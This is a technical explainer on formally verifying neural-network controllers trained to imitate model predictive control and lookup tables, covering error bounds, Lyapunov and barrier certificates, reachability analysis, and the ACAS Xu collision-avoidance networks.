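Hertneck and colleagues solved the reactor's MPC problem at 1.6 million states on a fine grid and trained a tanh network with hidden layers of 2, 50 and 50 neurons on the results. They tested the small-error condition by simulation. From each random starting state, they ran the network on the plant model until the state reached the terminal set, and counted the run as a pass if the imitation error stayed within ε at every step. They scored whole runs because these are independent of one another, unlike the states within a run.

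If a fraction m of n runs pass, Hoeffding's inequality says with confidence 1 − δ that the true pass rate is at least

m − √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)).

For the reactor, 99.87% of 34,980 runs passed. With δ = 0.01, the square-root term is 0.0087, so the pass rate is at least 99% with 99% confidence. The procedure took about 500 hours on a quad-core PC. The network computes an action in 3 milliseconds, compared with 0.71 seconds for the MPC.

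The number of runs does not depend on the number of state variables, and the method works for any kind of network and plant. But the result is a statement about random starting states, and its strength depends on their distribution. Raising the guaranteed rate from 99% to 99.9% would also take at least 2.6 million runs, even if every run passed.

About 45 of the reactor's runs failed, so the small-error condition does not hold for this network. The failed runs may still have been stable, because the condition is sufficient for stability but not necessary. The test already simulates every run to the end, so counting the runs that reach the terminal set within the limits would give the same kind of guarantee without a robust expert. The robust-expert argument is more useful when someone can prove the error bound for every state.

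### Worst-case error by mixed-integer programming

*Stability Verification of Neural Network Controllers using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Schwan, Jones and Kuhn, 2022) proves such a bound for MPC with a linear plant model, a quadratic cost and linear limits. It encodes the ReLU network and the MPC law in a single mixed-integer program with a shared state x, and maximises the difference between their actions. The network is encoded with the usual on/off variable for each neuron. The MPC law is harder to encode because its action is the solution of another optimisation problem.

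They replace that inner problem by its optimality conditions. A one-step example shows how this works. Suppose the cart's expert chose the action a that minimises ½(a − 2p − v)² subject to a ≤ 2. At the optimum there is a multiplier λ ≥ 0 with

a − 2p − v + λ = 0,

and either λ = 0 or a = 2. So the expert commands 2p + v if that is at most 2, and 2 otherwise. A variable b that is 0 or 1 expresses the choice through two inequalities:

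λ ≤ Mb, 2 − a ≤ M(1 − b),

where M is a large constant. A real MPC problem has one such variable for every limit at every predicted step. If M is too small, the inequalities exclude genuine solutions, and the computed worst error may be too low. If it is too large, the solver becomes numerically unstable. Schwan and colleagues therefore compute suitable values of M with auxiliary programs before the main one.

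Their example is a DC-DC power converter with two state variables (a current and a voltage) and one action, the duty cycle, which the MPC keeps between 0 and 1. They designed a tube MPC with a 20-step horizon that tolerates disturbances up to 0.1, and trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 50 neurons on 5,000 of the MPC's actions. The network's worst-case error was 0.073, which is below 0.1, so it respects the limits and brings the state to the set E from every state where the tube MPC has a solution, without the exceptions in the reactor's guarantee.

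The converter's own switching also disturbs the action, and engineers normally use the tolerance of a tube MPC to absorb that. Here the network uses 0.073 of the 0.1 tolerance, which leaves 0.027 for the hardware.

The solver's running time grew exponentially with the number of neurons and layers and also rose with the MPC's horizon, because every neuron and every limit adds a binary variable. The number of state variables affects running time only indirectly. Schwan and colleagues recommend deep, narrow networks over shallow, wide ones because depth adds more expressive power per neuron. The encoding is exact only for piecewise linear networks, so it would not have worked for the reactor's tanh network.

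### Tolerances that depend on the state

A single ε for all of X ignores that the expert can often tolerate much larger errors far from the target than close to it. A network that is off by even 0.01 near the target will never settle there exactly. *Reliably-stabilizing piecewise-affine neural network controllers* (Fabiani and Goulart, 2021) therefore adds a condition on the error's slope (its Lipschitz constant) near the target. If the error is zero at the target and grows slowly enough around it, the disturbance fades as the machine approaches, and the machine converges to the target itself. For the cart, V′ stays negative if the error is less than 0.63 times the distance from the centre. The ReLU imitator does not meet this condition, because its error at p < 0, v = 0 is twice the distance from the centre.

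Fabiani and Goulart's conditions apply to an ordinary MPC, without a robust redesign, but trained networks rarely meet them. Schwan and colleagues tested the conditions on a frictionless cart with a limited push. A worst-case error below 0.1673 was enough for convergence to a neighbourhood of the target, and sufficiently large networks achieved that. Convergence to the target itself required an error below 0.0010 and a slope below 0.0436. No network met the error limit, and the slopes were generally orders of magnitude too large. A network can match the MPC's values closely and still have many small kinks with steep slopes. Fabiani and Goulart call the conditions conservative and note that a network that fails them may still behave well.

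Schwan and colleagues also measure the error in units of the MPC's own cost. They force the MPC to start with the imitator's action, let it plan the remaining steps as well as it can, and compute how much more this plan costs than the optimal one. The textbook stability proof still works, and the optimal cost J falls under the imitator's control too, if the extra cost is less than S(x₀, a₀), the cost of the current step, by a margin proportional to the squared distance from the target. They proved stability for a second converter network this way, although its worst-case error was 0.24 and its expert was an ordinary MPC not designed to tolerate errors. J falls wherever the condition holds, but the machine might still leave that set of states, and the region they could prove safe was very small compared with the tube MPC's.

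*Stability-Aware Imitation Learning from Model Predictive Control for Autonomous Vehicle Lateral Control* (Vu, Nguyen and colleagues, September 2026) uses the same extra cost as a training loss for a network that steers a car. Unlike the usual loss, the extra cost reflects that two steering errors of equal size can have very different consequences, for example in a sharp bend or when the steering is close to its limit.

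Their certificate, which is separate from this loss, is a quadratic Lyapunov function for the network in closed loop with a linear model of the car's sideways motion. The derivation bounds the network's activation functions with inequalities, and the proof holds if the largest eigenvalue of a matrix has the right sign. During training, a barrier term keeps that eigenvalue from changing sign. The linear model assumes small slip angles and tyre forces proportional to them. It omits the road's curvature because the derivation treats curvature as a known command or assumes that a separate steering term compensates for it. Vu and colleagues thus certify the stability of a local model, which belongs with the direct stability proofs. Their proof does not bound the distance between the network and the MPC or use the MPC's own guarantee.

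### Training to a prescribed error

Alsmeier and colleagues try to secure the error bound in advance, through the density of the training data. Suppose that the expert's action changes by at most L_E per unit of distance in the state space and the network's by at most L_N. Suppose also that the error at the training points is at most ε₀ and that no state in X is further than δ from a training point. The error anywhere in X is then at most

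ε₀ + (L_E + L_N)δ,

since moving from the nearest training point can change each action by only so much. To guarantee a given ε > ε₀, the engineer needs δ ≤ (ε − ε₀)/(L_E + L_N). If the MPC is robust to disturbances of size ε, the imitator inherits its stability and there is nothing left to check after training.

In practice, there is a circularity, because nobody knows L_N and ε₀ until the network has been trained. The bounds can also be very loose. In their pendulum test, Alsmeier and colleagues used 350 grid points and networks with two hidden layers of ten neurons each. Their better network had ε₀ = 1.82 and L_N = 208. On a square grid of 350 points over their range of states, every state is within about 0.19 of a training point. Even if L_E were zero, the formula would guarantee only that the error is below about 41, while holding this pendulum horizontal takes a torque of 9.81. Reducing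 the guaranteed error to 2.8 with the same network would need over half a million points.

The test therefore did not certify a useful ε, and both networks broke the MPC's constraints while swinging the pendulum up. However, a modified loss improved both quantities in the formula, reducing ε₀ from 3.23 to 1.82 and L_N from 384 to 208 compared with ordinary training. This loss penalises large weights and also trains the network to match the slope of the MPC's action at each data point.

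### When bound propagation can make the comparison

A bound-propagation verifier can compare the imitator with the expert whenever the expert is also a computation graph, such as a written control law or another network. The expert might, for instance, be a large network that the engineer wants to replace with a smaller one. If the expert is a lookup table, the verifier can check one cell at a time, comparing the imitator with the formula or constant that applies there. Unlike the mixed-integer encoding, bound propagation also works for tanh networks.

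Bound propagation works on a computation graph, where each value is calculated from earlier ones. An optimisation problem does not have this structure, because its optimality conditions are equations and inequalities that all the unknowns must satisfy together. There are several ways around this.

One approach is to solve the MPC problem for all states in advance. *Stability and feasibility of neural network-based controllers via output range analysis* (Karg and Lucia, 2020) uses the fact that a linear MPC's action is a piecewise linear function of the state. In the one-step example, the expert's action is (2p + v) − ReLU(2p + v − 2), which a verifier can handle like any other graph. For a full MPC problem, an engineer can compute a list of regions with a linear law for each, a method called explicit MPC, and the verifier can go through the list region by region. But the number of regions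 can grow exponentially with the number of state variables and limits, which is often why the engineer wanted a network instead.

Another way is to unroll the solver. If it runs a fixed number of gradient steps and clips the result after each one, it consists only of matrix products and clipping, so it is also a computation graph. The verifier then compares the learned controller with the truncated solver, so ε must also include the truncated solver's distance from the true optimum. The bounds also loosen with each unrolled step.

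The engineer can also choose a robust reference controller that did not supply the training data. For example, a network that imitates a human driver inherits the guarantee of a robust lane-keeping law if it stays within ε of that law throughout X. But a smaller ε leaves the network less room to differ from the law, which reduces the benefit of learning from a person.

Clipping the network's output to the actuator's limits is worthwhile whatever the reference. Karg and Lucia show that two extra ReLU layers can do this exactly, so the limits hold in every state without verification. If the expert respects the same limits, clipping also can't increase the imitation error.

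Users can now state the comparison between the two controllers directly in VNN-LIB, the format the verification competition uses for its properties. Ladner and colleagues report that the original version could not express a property involving several networks, or several uses of one network, so the two controllers had to be merged into one file beforehand. VNN-LIB 2.0, released in 2026, allows several network declarations and nonlinear operations. Every benchmark in the competition's regular track came with a 2.0 version. The tools could handle most of these, and fell back on the old format for constructs they didn't support. Even with the new format, the result will be loose if the tool bounds each declared network separately.

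### Jumps in the expert's action

For some experts, the optimal action jumps at the boundary between two plans, such as steering a car left or right around an obstacle, or swinging a hanging pendulum up in one direction or the other. Alsmeier and colleagues have to assume that the expert has no such jumps, because nonlinear MPC doesn't rule them out.

A continuous network can't reproduce a jump in the expert's actions. At two neighbouring states on either side of the line, the network's actions are almost the same while the expert's differ by the size of the jump, J, so the network must be off by about J/2 or more at one of them. If the cart's expert always pushed with its full force of 3.5 in one direction or the other, J would be 7, and every continuous imitator would have an error of at least 3.5 somewhere. If ε is less than J/2, no amount of data and no training method can make the small-error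 condition true.

The engineer can train a separate network for each side and let a written rule choose between them, so that each comparison stays on one side of the jump. The engineer can also exclude a narrow band around the line from the comparison, but must then prove separately that the machine never enters the band or is safe inside it. That proof can fail because the network may be unsafe there. For example, a network that averages between passing an obstacle on the left and passing it on the right steers straight at the obstacle.

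## How is the imitator's own closed loop verified?

A network that commanded 4p + 2v on the cart would fail the bound on imitation error but would still bring the cart to rest at the centre. An engineer can prove this without referring to the expert, by giving the verifier the imitator, the plant model and a certificate as one computation graph. A certificate is a function of the state whose changes along every trajectory prove the property, and the verifier checks it by proving an inequality over a box of states. This also works for imitators of human experts, where there is no formula to compare the network with. The difficulty is finding the certificate.

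### The Lyapunov condition

Most digital controllers act at fixed intervals, so it is enough to compare the Lyapunov function V from one step to the next. Let x⁺ = f(x, imitator(x)) be the state that follows x. V must be zero at the target and positive elsewhere, and for some κ between 0 and 1 it must satisfy

V(x⁺) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x).

After k steps, V is at most (1 − κ)ᵏ times its starting value, so the state approaches the target.

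With steps of 0.1 time units, a simple model of the cart is p⁺ = p + 0.1v, v⁺ = v − 0.1·action. The expert's function V = 7p² + 2pv + 3v² still works in this model. With the action 2p + v,

V(x⁺) − V(x) = −0.28p² + 0.08pv − 0.32v²,

which is negative everywhere except at the centre, and the condition holds with κ = 0.03.

The ReLU imitator fails the same test at every state where the cart gets stuck, so the verifier reports "falsified". Choosing a different V would not help, because at those states the next state equals the current one, so any function has the same value at both.

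A counterexample is usually less conclusive. Suppose the engineer had tried V = p² + v² on the expert. The expert is stable, but at p = 0.5, v = −0.1, this V rises from 0.26 to 0.276 in one step. "Falsified" therefore means this certificate fails for this controller, and another certificate may succeed.

The next examples use the other network from earlier, 2·ReLU(p) − 2·ReLU(−p) + v. It equals the expert's law, but the verifier cannot use that fact.

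### Which states have to pass

Proving the Lyapunov condition on a box is not enough, because the state can leave the box. At p = v = 1, for example, the cart's next position is 1.1, outside the square, where nothing has been proved. Earlier methods proved that V decreases over the whole box, then kept only the largest region V < ρ that fits inside it. For the cart, ρ = 20/7.

Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, identify two drawbacks. V has to decrease even in corners of the box that the final region leaves out, and the region has to stop growing as soon as it touches the edge of the box. They prove a different condition for every x in the box:

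(V(x⁺) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) and x⁺ is in the box), or V(x) ≥ ρ.

The certified region S consists of the states in the box with V < ρ. For a state in S, the second alternative is false, so the first holds. Then V(x⁺) ≤ V(x) < ρ and x⁺ is in the box, so x⁺ is also in S. The same argument applies at every step, so the machine never leaves S and V shrinks towards zero.

The "or" also moves the test V < ρ into the property, so the input set can stay a box. α,β-CROWN searches boxes, and S is not a box because V determines its shape. "And" becomes the minimum of two margins, and "or" becomes the maximum. Both are easy to build from ReLUs, since max(a, b) = a + ReLU(b − a), so the whole condition becomes one function F.

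For the cart, ρ can rise from 20/7 to 3.75, the value of V at p = −0.5, v = 1, from which the next step lands exactly on the edge of the square. The certified region grows by about a quarter, and the lines v = 1 and v = −1 now cut off part of it. Yang and colleagues find the largest provable ρ by bisection, running the verifier once for each value they try.

The new condition mattered most for a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane. When training required a decrease over the whole box, the attack always found counterexamples. With the new condition, α,β-CROWN verified the trained controller in 1.1 hours.

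### Close to the target

At the target, V(x⁺) and V(x) are both zero, so the decrease cannot be strict. The boxes around the target are also hard to verify. In the cart example, the network has no biases and V is quadratic, so halving both p and v divides V, its decrease and the error of the verifier's bounds by four. If the verifier needs 100 boxes for the ring of states between distances 1 and 1/2 from the target, it needs another 100 for the ring between 1/2 and 1/4, and so on without end. Yang and colleagues changed the splitting rule to favour cuts through the target, where the bounds must be tightest, but a tiny region around it always remains unverified.

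One remedy is a tolerance. In the example program of their α,β-CROWN tutorial, Li and colleagues check that

V(x⁺) − (1 − κ)V(x) < ε, with κ = 0.1 and ε = 10⁻⁶.

V then still falls wherever it is above ε/κ = 10⁻⁵. This proves that the machine ends up in the region V ≤ 10⁻⁵, but not that it reaches the target.

Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, exclude a small region V ≤ c₁ instead. They work in continuous time and prove two things:

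1. V′ is negative wherever V lies between c₁ and a larger value c₂.
2. Wherever the region V ≤ c₂ meets the edge of the box, the machine moves inwards.

Every trajectory that starts in V ≤ c₂ then enters V ≤ c₁ in finite time and stays there. Earlier work left out a small rectangle, which gives no such guarantee inside it. The verifier can also adjust c₁ and c₂ as it runs. When it finds a counterexample in the part with the worst bound, it narrows the range between c₁ and c₂ to exclude that state. The new condition covers fewer states, so every part already proved stays proved and bisection is unnecessary.

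For many machines, stopping within a fraction of a millimetre of the target is nearly as good as stopping exactly on it. If the difference matters, the controller can follow a linear law near the target, so that standard linear theory covers the region excluded from the verification. Karg and Lucia modify a trained imitator so that it matches the linear-quadratic regulator, the optimal linear law, in a region around the target.

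Yang and colleagues also guarantee that the target is an equilibrium of the closed loop by subtracting the network's output at the target from its output at every state and adding the action that holds the machine still there. The two-stage paper reports that two earlier methods handled this incorrectly, so their proofs of convergence were unsound.

### Barrier functions

Some properties only require that the machine never enters a forbidden set, such as the area beyond the end of the track. The certificate for this is a barrier function B, which is negative in every forbidden state. Wherever B ≥ 0, it must satisfy

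B′ + αB ≥ 0

for some α > 0. B may fall while it is positive, but only more and more slowly as it approaches zero, so a machine that starts with B ≥ 0 keeps B ≥ 0.

This makes it possible to prove that the cart's original imitator, the one that gets stuck, stays on the track from some starting states. In the triangle p ≤ −|v|, its action is v, so p′ = v and v′ = −v, and p + v stays constant. The function B = 1 + p + v therefore has B′ = 0 there and meets the condition for any α. The cart also cannot leave the triangle, because it slows down along a line of constant p + v until it stops. So from any start in the triangle with p + v ≥ −1, the cart stays on the track, although it usually stops short of the centre.

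The target causes no difficulty in a barrier proof, because B′ is zero there while αB is positive. In *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025) found that the hard states are those where B or the left-hand side of the condition is close to zero. They use tanh networks as barrier functions and bound each network's gradient layer by layer, with McCormick envelopes for the products. They split the state space into simplices (triangles in two dimensions) instead of boxes.

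Bound propagation was faster than dReal, a general-purpose solver for nonlinear formulas, on the same networks. For two barrier networks with two layers of 64 neurons, dReal took 11 and 30 minutes, while bound propagation took 1.7 and 5.8 seconds. dReal timed out on a third network of that size, which bound propagation verified in 25 seconds. Bound propagation took 145 seconds on a larger network, with layers of 128, 256 and 128 neurons. Its slowest case took 36 minutes and involved about three million regions, on a graphics card with only 6 GB of memory.

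Unlike the condition above, theirs requires only that some allowed action keeps B′ + αB non-negative, not that a particular controller picks such an action. To verify an imitator, the engineer has to put the imitator's own action into B′. The weaker result is still useful for a safety filter, a program that replaces the network's action whenever it would break the condition, because it guarantees that the filter always has a safe action to choose.

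### Reachability and the wrapping effect

Reachability analysis verifies the closed loop without a certificate. The verifier bounds the next state over a box of starting states, which gives a new box, and then repeats the calculation from that box. If no box up to step k contains a forbidden state, the system is safe for k steps from any state in the first box.

The boxes tend to grow even when the true set of states does not. The cart's original imitator is an almost pure example. Where v ≤ −|p|, its action is p, and the cart's state moves in a circle around the centre. Suppose the cart's possible states form a square as it enters this region, small enough that the region's edges make no practical difference. By the time the cart leaves, the square has made a quarter turn and is exactly as wide as before.

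A verifier that draws a new upright box after every step instead gets boxes that keep growing. A square turned through an angle θ needs an upright box cos θ + sin θ times as wide. The next step turns that larger box, including the corners that contain no real states, and encloses it in a still larger one.

| Boxes drawn during the quarter turn | Width of the last box, relative to the first |
|---|---|
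| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 2.9 |
| 16 | 4.2 |
| Limit of ever smaller steps | 4.8 |

This growth is the wrapping effect. Shorter time steps make it worse here, because the verifier wraps the set more often. Unstable neurons and the plant's nonlinear terms add further error.

Unrolling avoids the intermediate boxes. The engineer chains several copies of the closed loop in a single graph, and the verifier bounds the last state as a function of the first. In the example, the backward pass through 16 copies multiplies the 16 rotations together before computing the worst case. Their product is a quarter turn, so the box does not grow.

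Unrolling k steps into one graph takes about k² times as long as bounding a single step, because the time to bound every neuron grows with the square of the number of layers. Bounding the steps separately takes only k times as long. Neurons in the later copies also have wider pre-activation bounds, so more of them are unstable. A reasonable compromise is to unroll a few steps, enclose the reachable states in a box, and start again from that box.

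Splitting the starting set also helps. If the verifier cuts the square into 100 smaller ones and follows each for 16 steps, every small box still grows by a factor of 4.2, but together they cover a region only 1.3 times as wide as the true one. Splitting requires much more computation as the number of state variables grows.

Karg and Lucia verify ReLU networks trained to imitate MPC on linear plants. They exactly encode k steps of the closed loop as one mixed-integer program, with a binary variable for every neuron at every step. They also show that checking a single step can be enough to prove that the plant never leaves a set C. The proof holds if every state in C leads to a state in C and the actions stay within their limits. Reachability analysis over a fixed number of steps can complement this proof, or a Lyapunov proof, by showing that the plant reaches the certified region from states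 outside it.

### Training a controller and its certificate together

Most published controllers with a Lyapunov proof from α,β-CROWN were not trained by imitation. Yang and colleagues train the controller and the Lyapunov function V together so that the proof will hold. In each round, they use projected gradient descent to find states that violate the Lyapunov condition, then train to reduce the violation there. They also penalize large weights, which makes the bounds tighter. They run the formal verifier only after training.

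The engineer can also train an observer, a second network that estimates the state from sensor readings. The verifier must then treat the estimation errors as additional state variables, so a pendulum whose controller receives only the angle has four state variables instead of two. Yang and colleagues verified such a pendulum and a quadrotor that measures distances with a lidar sensor.

A network without known counterexamples can still have loose bounds, which lengthen the verifier's search. *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2024) therefore includes the verifier's bounds in the training loss. Each training example is a box of states, and the loss contains the guaranteed upper limit on the violation anywhere in that box. Bound propagation is differentiable, so gradient descent can reduce this limit. After every epoch, the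 method splits each unproved box along the side that gives the lowest loss.

For the planar quadrotor, the number of boxes grew from about 46,000 to 29 million, and 95.6% of them needed no further splitting at the end of training. α,β-CROWN can load such boxes and continue from there. For the lidar quadrotor, verification took 0.8 hours with its boxes loaded and did not finish within 12 hours without them.

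The loss also needs a term that rewards a large certified region. Otherwise, training could satisfy the "or" condition by making V exceed ρ almost everywhere, which would leave almost no states certified.

| Plant | State variables | Yang and colleagues: time, certified volume | Shi and colleagues: time, certified volume | Share of the box (Shi and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, large torque | 2 | 33 s, 239 | 1.8 s, 505 | 88% |
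| Vehicle following a path, large steering limit | 2 | 39 s, 18.3 | 3.0 s, 20.8 | 58% |
| Pendulum, angle sensor only | 4 | 94 s, 6.3 | 5.3 s, 12.2 | 52% |
| Pole balanced on a cart | 4 | – | 2.7 s, 1.35 | 8% |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | 1.1 h, 3.3 | 49 s, 54 | 1% |
| Planar quadrotor, lidar only | 8 | 8.9 h, 6.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.8 h, 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.1% |

These times are for verification alone. Certified training of the lidar quadrotor's controller took two hours, compared with 7.5 minutes for the older method, but the total time still fell from 9.0 to 2.8 hours. For the planar quadrotor with full state information, the total time rose slightly, from 1.24 to 1.51 hours, but the region was 16 times larger.

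The last column is calculated from the certified volumes and the box sizes. Part of the decline is geometric, since an ellipsoid that touches every side of its box fills 8% of it in six dimensions and 1.6% in eight. Even allowing for this, the certified regions are small. The controllers are also tiny, with eight neurons per hidden layer, compared with 50 in the imitators of MPC for the chemical reactor and the power converter.

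Li and colleagues' two-stage method aims for larger regions. The first stage fits V to Zubov's function, which is 0 at the target and approaches 1 at the edge of the true region of attraction. Training uses states from both sides of the current estimate of that edge, and the box expands to include the states that converging trajectories pass through. The second stage removes counterexamples. On plants with two state variables, α,β-CROWN verified the results in about 4 seconds each, while dReal took between 2 minutes and 11 hours. For a pole on a cart, α,β-CROWN took 21 hours and dReal returned no answer.

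For the pole on a cart, the certified region was about 330 times larger than the best earlier one. The paper's headline figure of 150,000 times is for the planar quadrotor, but the only evidence for that full region is an attack that found no counterexample. The formal proof for the planar quadrotor covers a thin band around V = 0.2. It shows that the quadrotor can't leave the region inside the band, but not that it converges. For a 3D quadrotor with 12 state variables, the evidence is a million simulated trajectories that all converged.

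In one of their experiments, the cart-pole controllers passed the simulation test in every run after the first stage alone, but none passed the attack test or the formal test.

### What happens to the imitation

The loss functions of these methods do not involve an expert. Yang and colleagues use a classical linear controller, but only to choose which states the certified region should include. Further training an imitator to obtain a certificate will therefore change its behaviour, and the final proof does not show by how much.

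Training an imitator to satisfy the Lyapunov condition sometimes changes it for the better. The cart's original imitator violates the condition wherever it gets stuck. Training could remove these violations without changing its behaviour in the triangle where the demonstrations lie, and the network would have to move closer to the expert, guided by information from the certificate that the demonstrations lacked.

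In other cases, the certificate conflicts with the expert's commands. If the engineer had fixed V = p² + v², the command at p = 0.5, v = −0.1 would have to drop from the expert's 0.9 to below about 0.4 for V to decrease. Training would then weaken a good controller to suit a badly chosen V. Learning V together with the controller reduces this problem. So does keeping the imitation loss alongside the certificate's loss, although the engineer then has to choose how to weight them.

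The engineer can also freeze the imitator and train only V, which preserves everything the imitator learned from the expert. But if the search finds no certificate, the engineer doesn't know whether the controller is unstable or the search missed a V that would work. The imitator's bounds may also be so loose that verification never finishes. The choice between these options depends on why the expert was worth copying. A stability proof does not cover passenger comfort or energy use, so if the expert was good at those, the engineer has to test them again after any retraining of the imitator.

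### Proofs by sums of squares

A different family of methods proves the Lyapunov condition by algebra, without splitting. Take a machine with one state variable and the closed loop x⁺ = 0.8x − y, where y = ReLU(x). A ReLU always satisfies y(y − x) = 0, since its output is either 0 or x. With V = x²,

V(x) − V(x⁺) = x² − (0.8x − y)² = 0.36x² + 0.6y² − 1.6·y(y − x).

The last term is zero and the others are squares, so V falls by at least 0.36x² at every step. The proof covers all real x, including values near the target, which bound propagation handled poorly. A computer can search for such identities by semidefinite programming, a type of convex optimisation over matrices.

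*Stability and performance verification of dynamical systems controlled by neural networks* (2021) uses this approach to prove global stability with ReLU controllers. *Improved Sum-of-Squares Stability Verification of Neural-Network-Based Controllers* (2025) notes that the algebraic description is exact when the network uses only ReLUs and the plant is polynomial. Other activations, such as tanh, may need an outer approximation. *Contributions to Semialgebraic-Set-Based Stability Verification of Dynamical Systems with Neural-Network-Based Controllers* (2025) extends the exact description to more kinds of network, including recurrent ones, and solves a sequence of semidefinite programs that directly enlarge the estimated region of attraction. These methods analyse a finished network, so the imitator need not be changed.

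The same algebra can also become part of imitation itself. Yin and colleagues describe each activation by a quadratic inequality. For instance, if z is between −1 and 1, then w = tanh(z) lies between 0.76z and z, so

(w − 0.76z)(z − w) ≥ 0.

For a linear plant and a quadratic V, stability then follows from a convex condition on a matrix, and training can minimise the imitation loss subject to that condition. Havens and Hu (2021) do the same for linear imitators in *On Imitation Learning of Linear Control Policies*, fitting the expert's data by projected gradient descent or by a related method that alternates between fitting the data and restoring stability.

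Algebraic methods depend heavily on the structure of the problem. Yang and colleagues point out that sum-of-squares methods can't handle their lidar sensor, whose readings involve dividing by a cosine and are cut off at a maximum range. Li and colleagues add in their tutorial that such solvers make little use of graphics processors and typically scale poorly. Algebraic methods work best for small networks on linear or polynomial plants, where they can prove stability all the way to the target.

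## What did the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks show?

The ACAS Xu networks are 45 small ReLU networks that choose when an unmanned aircraft should turn to avoid another aircraft. They were trained to imitate a lookup table, and they are the most thoroughly studied controllers learned by imitation in this field. Verifiers have proved properties of these networks since 2017, but in 2022 two researchers showed that the same networks can steer a simulated aircraft into a collision.

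### From a table to 45 networks

Once a second, ACAS Xu gives the aircraft that carries it (the ownship) one of five advisories: clear of conflict, a weak left or right turn (1.5 degrees per second), or a strong left or right turn (3 degrees per second). *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) explains that the designers modelled an encounter as a Markov decision process, in which each advisory changes the state probabilistically and carries a penalty. They then used dynamic programming to compute a score for every advisory in every state, balancing the risk of collision against needless alerts. The system issues the advisory with the best score.

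Seven numbers describe the state: the distance and direction to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's relative heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. The table covers 120 million states, with five scores for each. It takes over 2 GB, even after the designers thinned it by a factor of 180. To fit on older avionics hardware, it would have to be under about 120 MB.

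Julian and colleagues first trained one large network, which took 2.4 MB. Its advisory differed from the table's in 2% of the table's states, compared with more than 6% for decision trees of up to 100 MB. But the network took 50 times as long as a table lookup, so they replaced it with 45 small ones, one for each combination of nine vertical-separation times and five previous advisories. Each small network takes the other five state variables as inputs and outputs five scores. Only one runs at a time, which makes the set about as fast as the table.

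A network trained with the ordinary squared-error loss reproduced only 72–74% of the table's turn advisories, because the two best advisories often have nearly equal scores and a small error can swap them. Julian and colleagues therefore penalised errors more heavily if they lowered the best advisory's score or raised another's. This increased the share to 90–94%.

The networks also had trouble reproducing jumps in the table. In some states, the designers had lowered the clear-of-conflict score to stop the system from ending an alert while the aircraft were still on course for a collision. This penalty was at least 15 points where the intruder was far away, and the networks blurred the edges of the region where it applied. Julian and colleagues removed the penalty from the training data and used a formula to add it to the network's output instead.

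They tested the small networks in 10 million simulated encounters with noisy sensors:

| Controller | Probability of a near mid-air collision |
|---|---|
| Table | 1.47 × 10⁻⁴ |
| First set of small networks | 1.85 × 10⁻⁴ |
| With the penalty outside the network | 1.56 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Also trained to allow for later adjustments to the scores | 1.45 × 10⁻⁴ |

The last set matches the table, but the difference of about 20 collisions in 10 million encounters is too small to show that it is safer. The networks that verifiers analyse are similar to these but have six layers of 50 neurons instead of 45, so the accuracy figures don't apply to them exactly.

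### Ten properties

Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on ten properties of these networks. Five of them appear here, with the total time Reluplex took on the networks it decided.

| No. | Property | Networks | Result in 2017 | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | If the intruder is distant and much slower, the clear-of-conflict score stays below a fixed threshold | 45 | proved for 41, timed out on 4 | 110 hours |
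| 3 | If the intruder is straight ahead and approaching, the advisory is not "clear of conflict" | 42 | proved for all | 8 hours |
| 5 | If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advisory is "strong right" | 1 | proved | 5 hours |
| 7 | If the vertical separation is large, the advisory is never a strong turn | 1 | timed out | – |
| 8 | If the vertical separation is large and the last advisory was "weak left", the next is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | counterexample | 11 hours |

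ACAS Xu selects the advisory with the lowest score, so to prove property 5, a verifier must show that "strong right" scores lower than each of the other four advisories for every input in the box.

Reluplex was run on 171 combinations of network and property, covering all ten properties. It proved the property in 130, found counterexamples in 36 and timed out on five. The listed times add up to about ten days. On eight simpler questions with a four-hour limit, the best of the general-purpose solvers tested answered three, while Reluplex answered all eight in at most 93 seconds each.

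All but one of the counterexamples concerned property 2, which requires that "clear of conflict" never has the worst score when the intruder is distant and slow. Katz and colleagues decided that this behaviour was acceptable because the networks strongly favour repeating the previous advisory. The fault was therefore in the property. The remaining counterexample, to property 8, was a real error in which the network disagreed with the table. Simulations had already suggested this disagreement, and Katz and colleagues said that retraining would address it.

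The properties are still a competition benchmark. Ladner and colleagues describe the 2026 version, which checks properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, 186 instances in total. Each instance has a time limit of 116 seconds, so that the whole set fits into six hours. Reluplex averaged more than 116 seconds on every property, and took 50 hours on property 6. A verifier that answers within the limit is faster than Reluplex was on average, though some of the gain comes from newer hardware.

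A second 2026 benchmark, Relusplitter, makes old instances harder. Its developers at George Mason University argue that many established benchmarks are now too easy or too hard to tell modern verifiers apart. They take instances from ACAS Xu and three other sets, and rewrite each network so that it computes the same function with more unstable neurons. One way to do this is to replace an always-on neuron whose value z lies between 1 and 3 with

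2 + ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z).

This always equals z, but both new neurons are unstable. Two networks with identical advisories can thus take very different times to verify.

### Comparing the networks with the table

The networks are least faithful to the lookup table in the states where the advisory matters most, those that call for a turn. A disagreement rate for the whole table hides this. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) compared five networks with the table state by state and found much lower agreement where the table calls for a turn than where it gives "clear of conflict". Julian and colleagues' figures show a similar pattern, with 2% of all advisories changed but 6–10% of the turns.

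Comparing the network with the table only at the table's stored states leaves the states in between unchecked. For those, the table uses the advisory of the nearest stored state, so its advisory is constant within a small box around each stored state. A verifier can therefore check, box by box, whether the network always gives the table's advisory. Safety Nets, a design that *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) develops further, combines these checks with a hybrid controller that uses the network where the check succeeds and the table elsewhere. If the boxes cover all states, the hybrid reproduces the table's advisories exactly.

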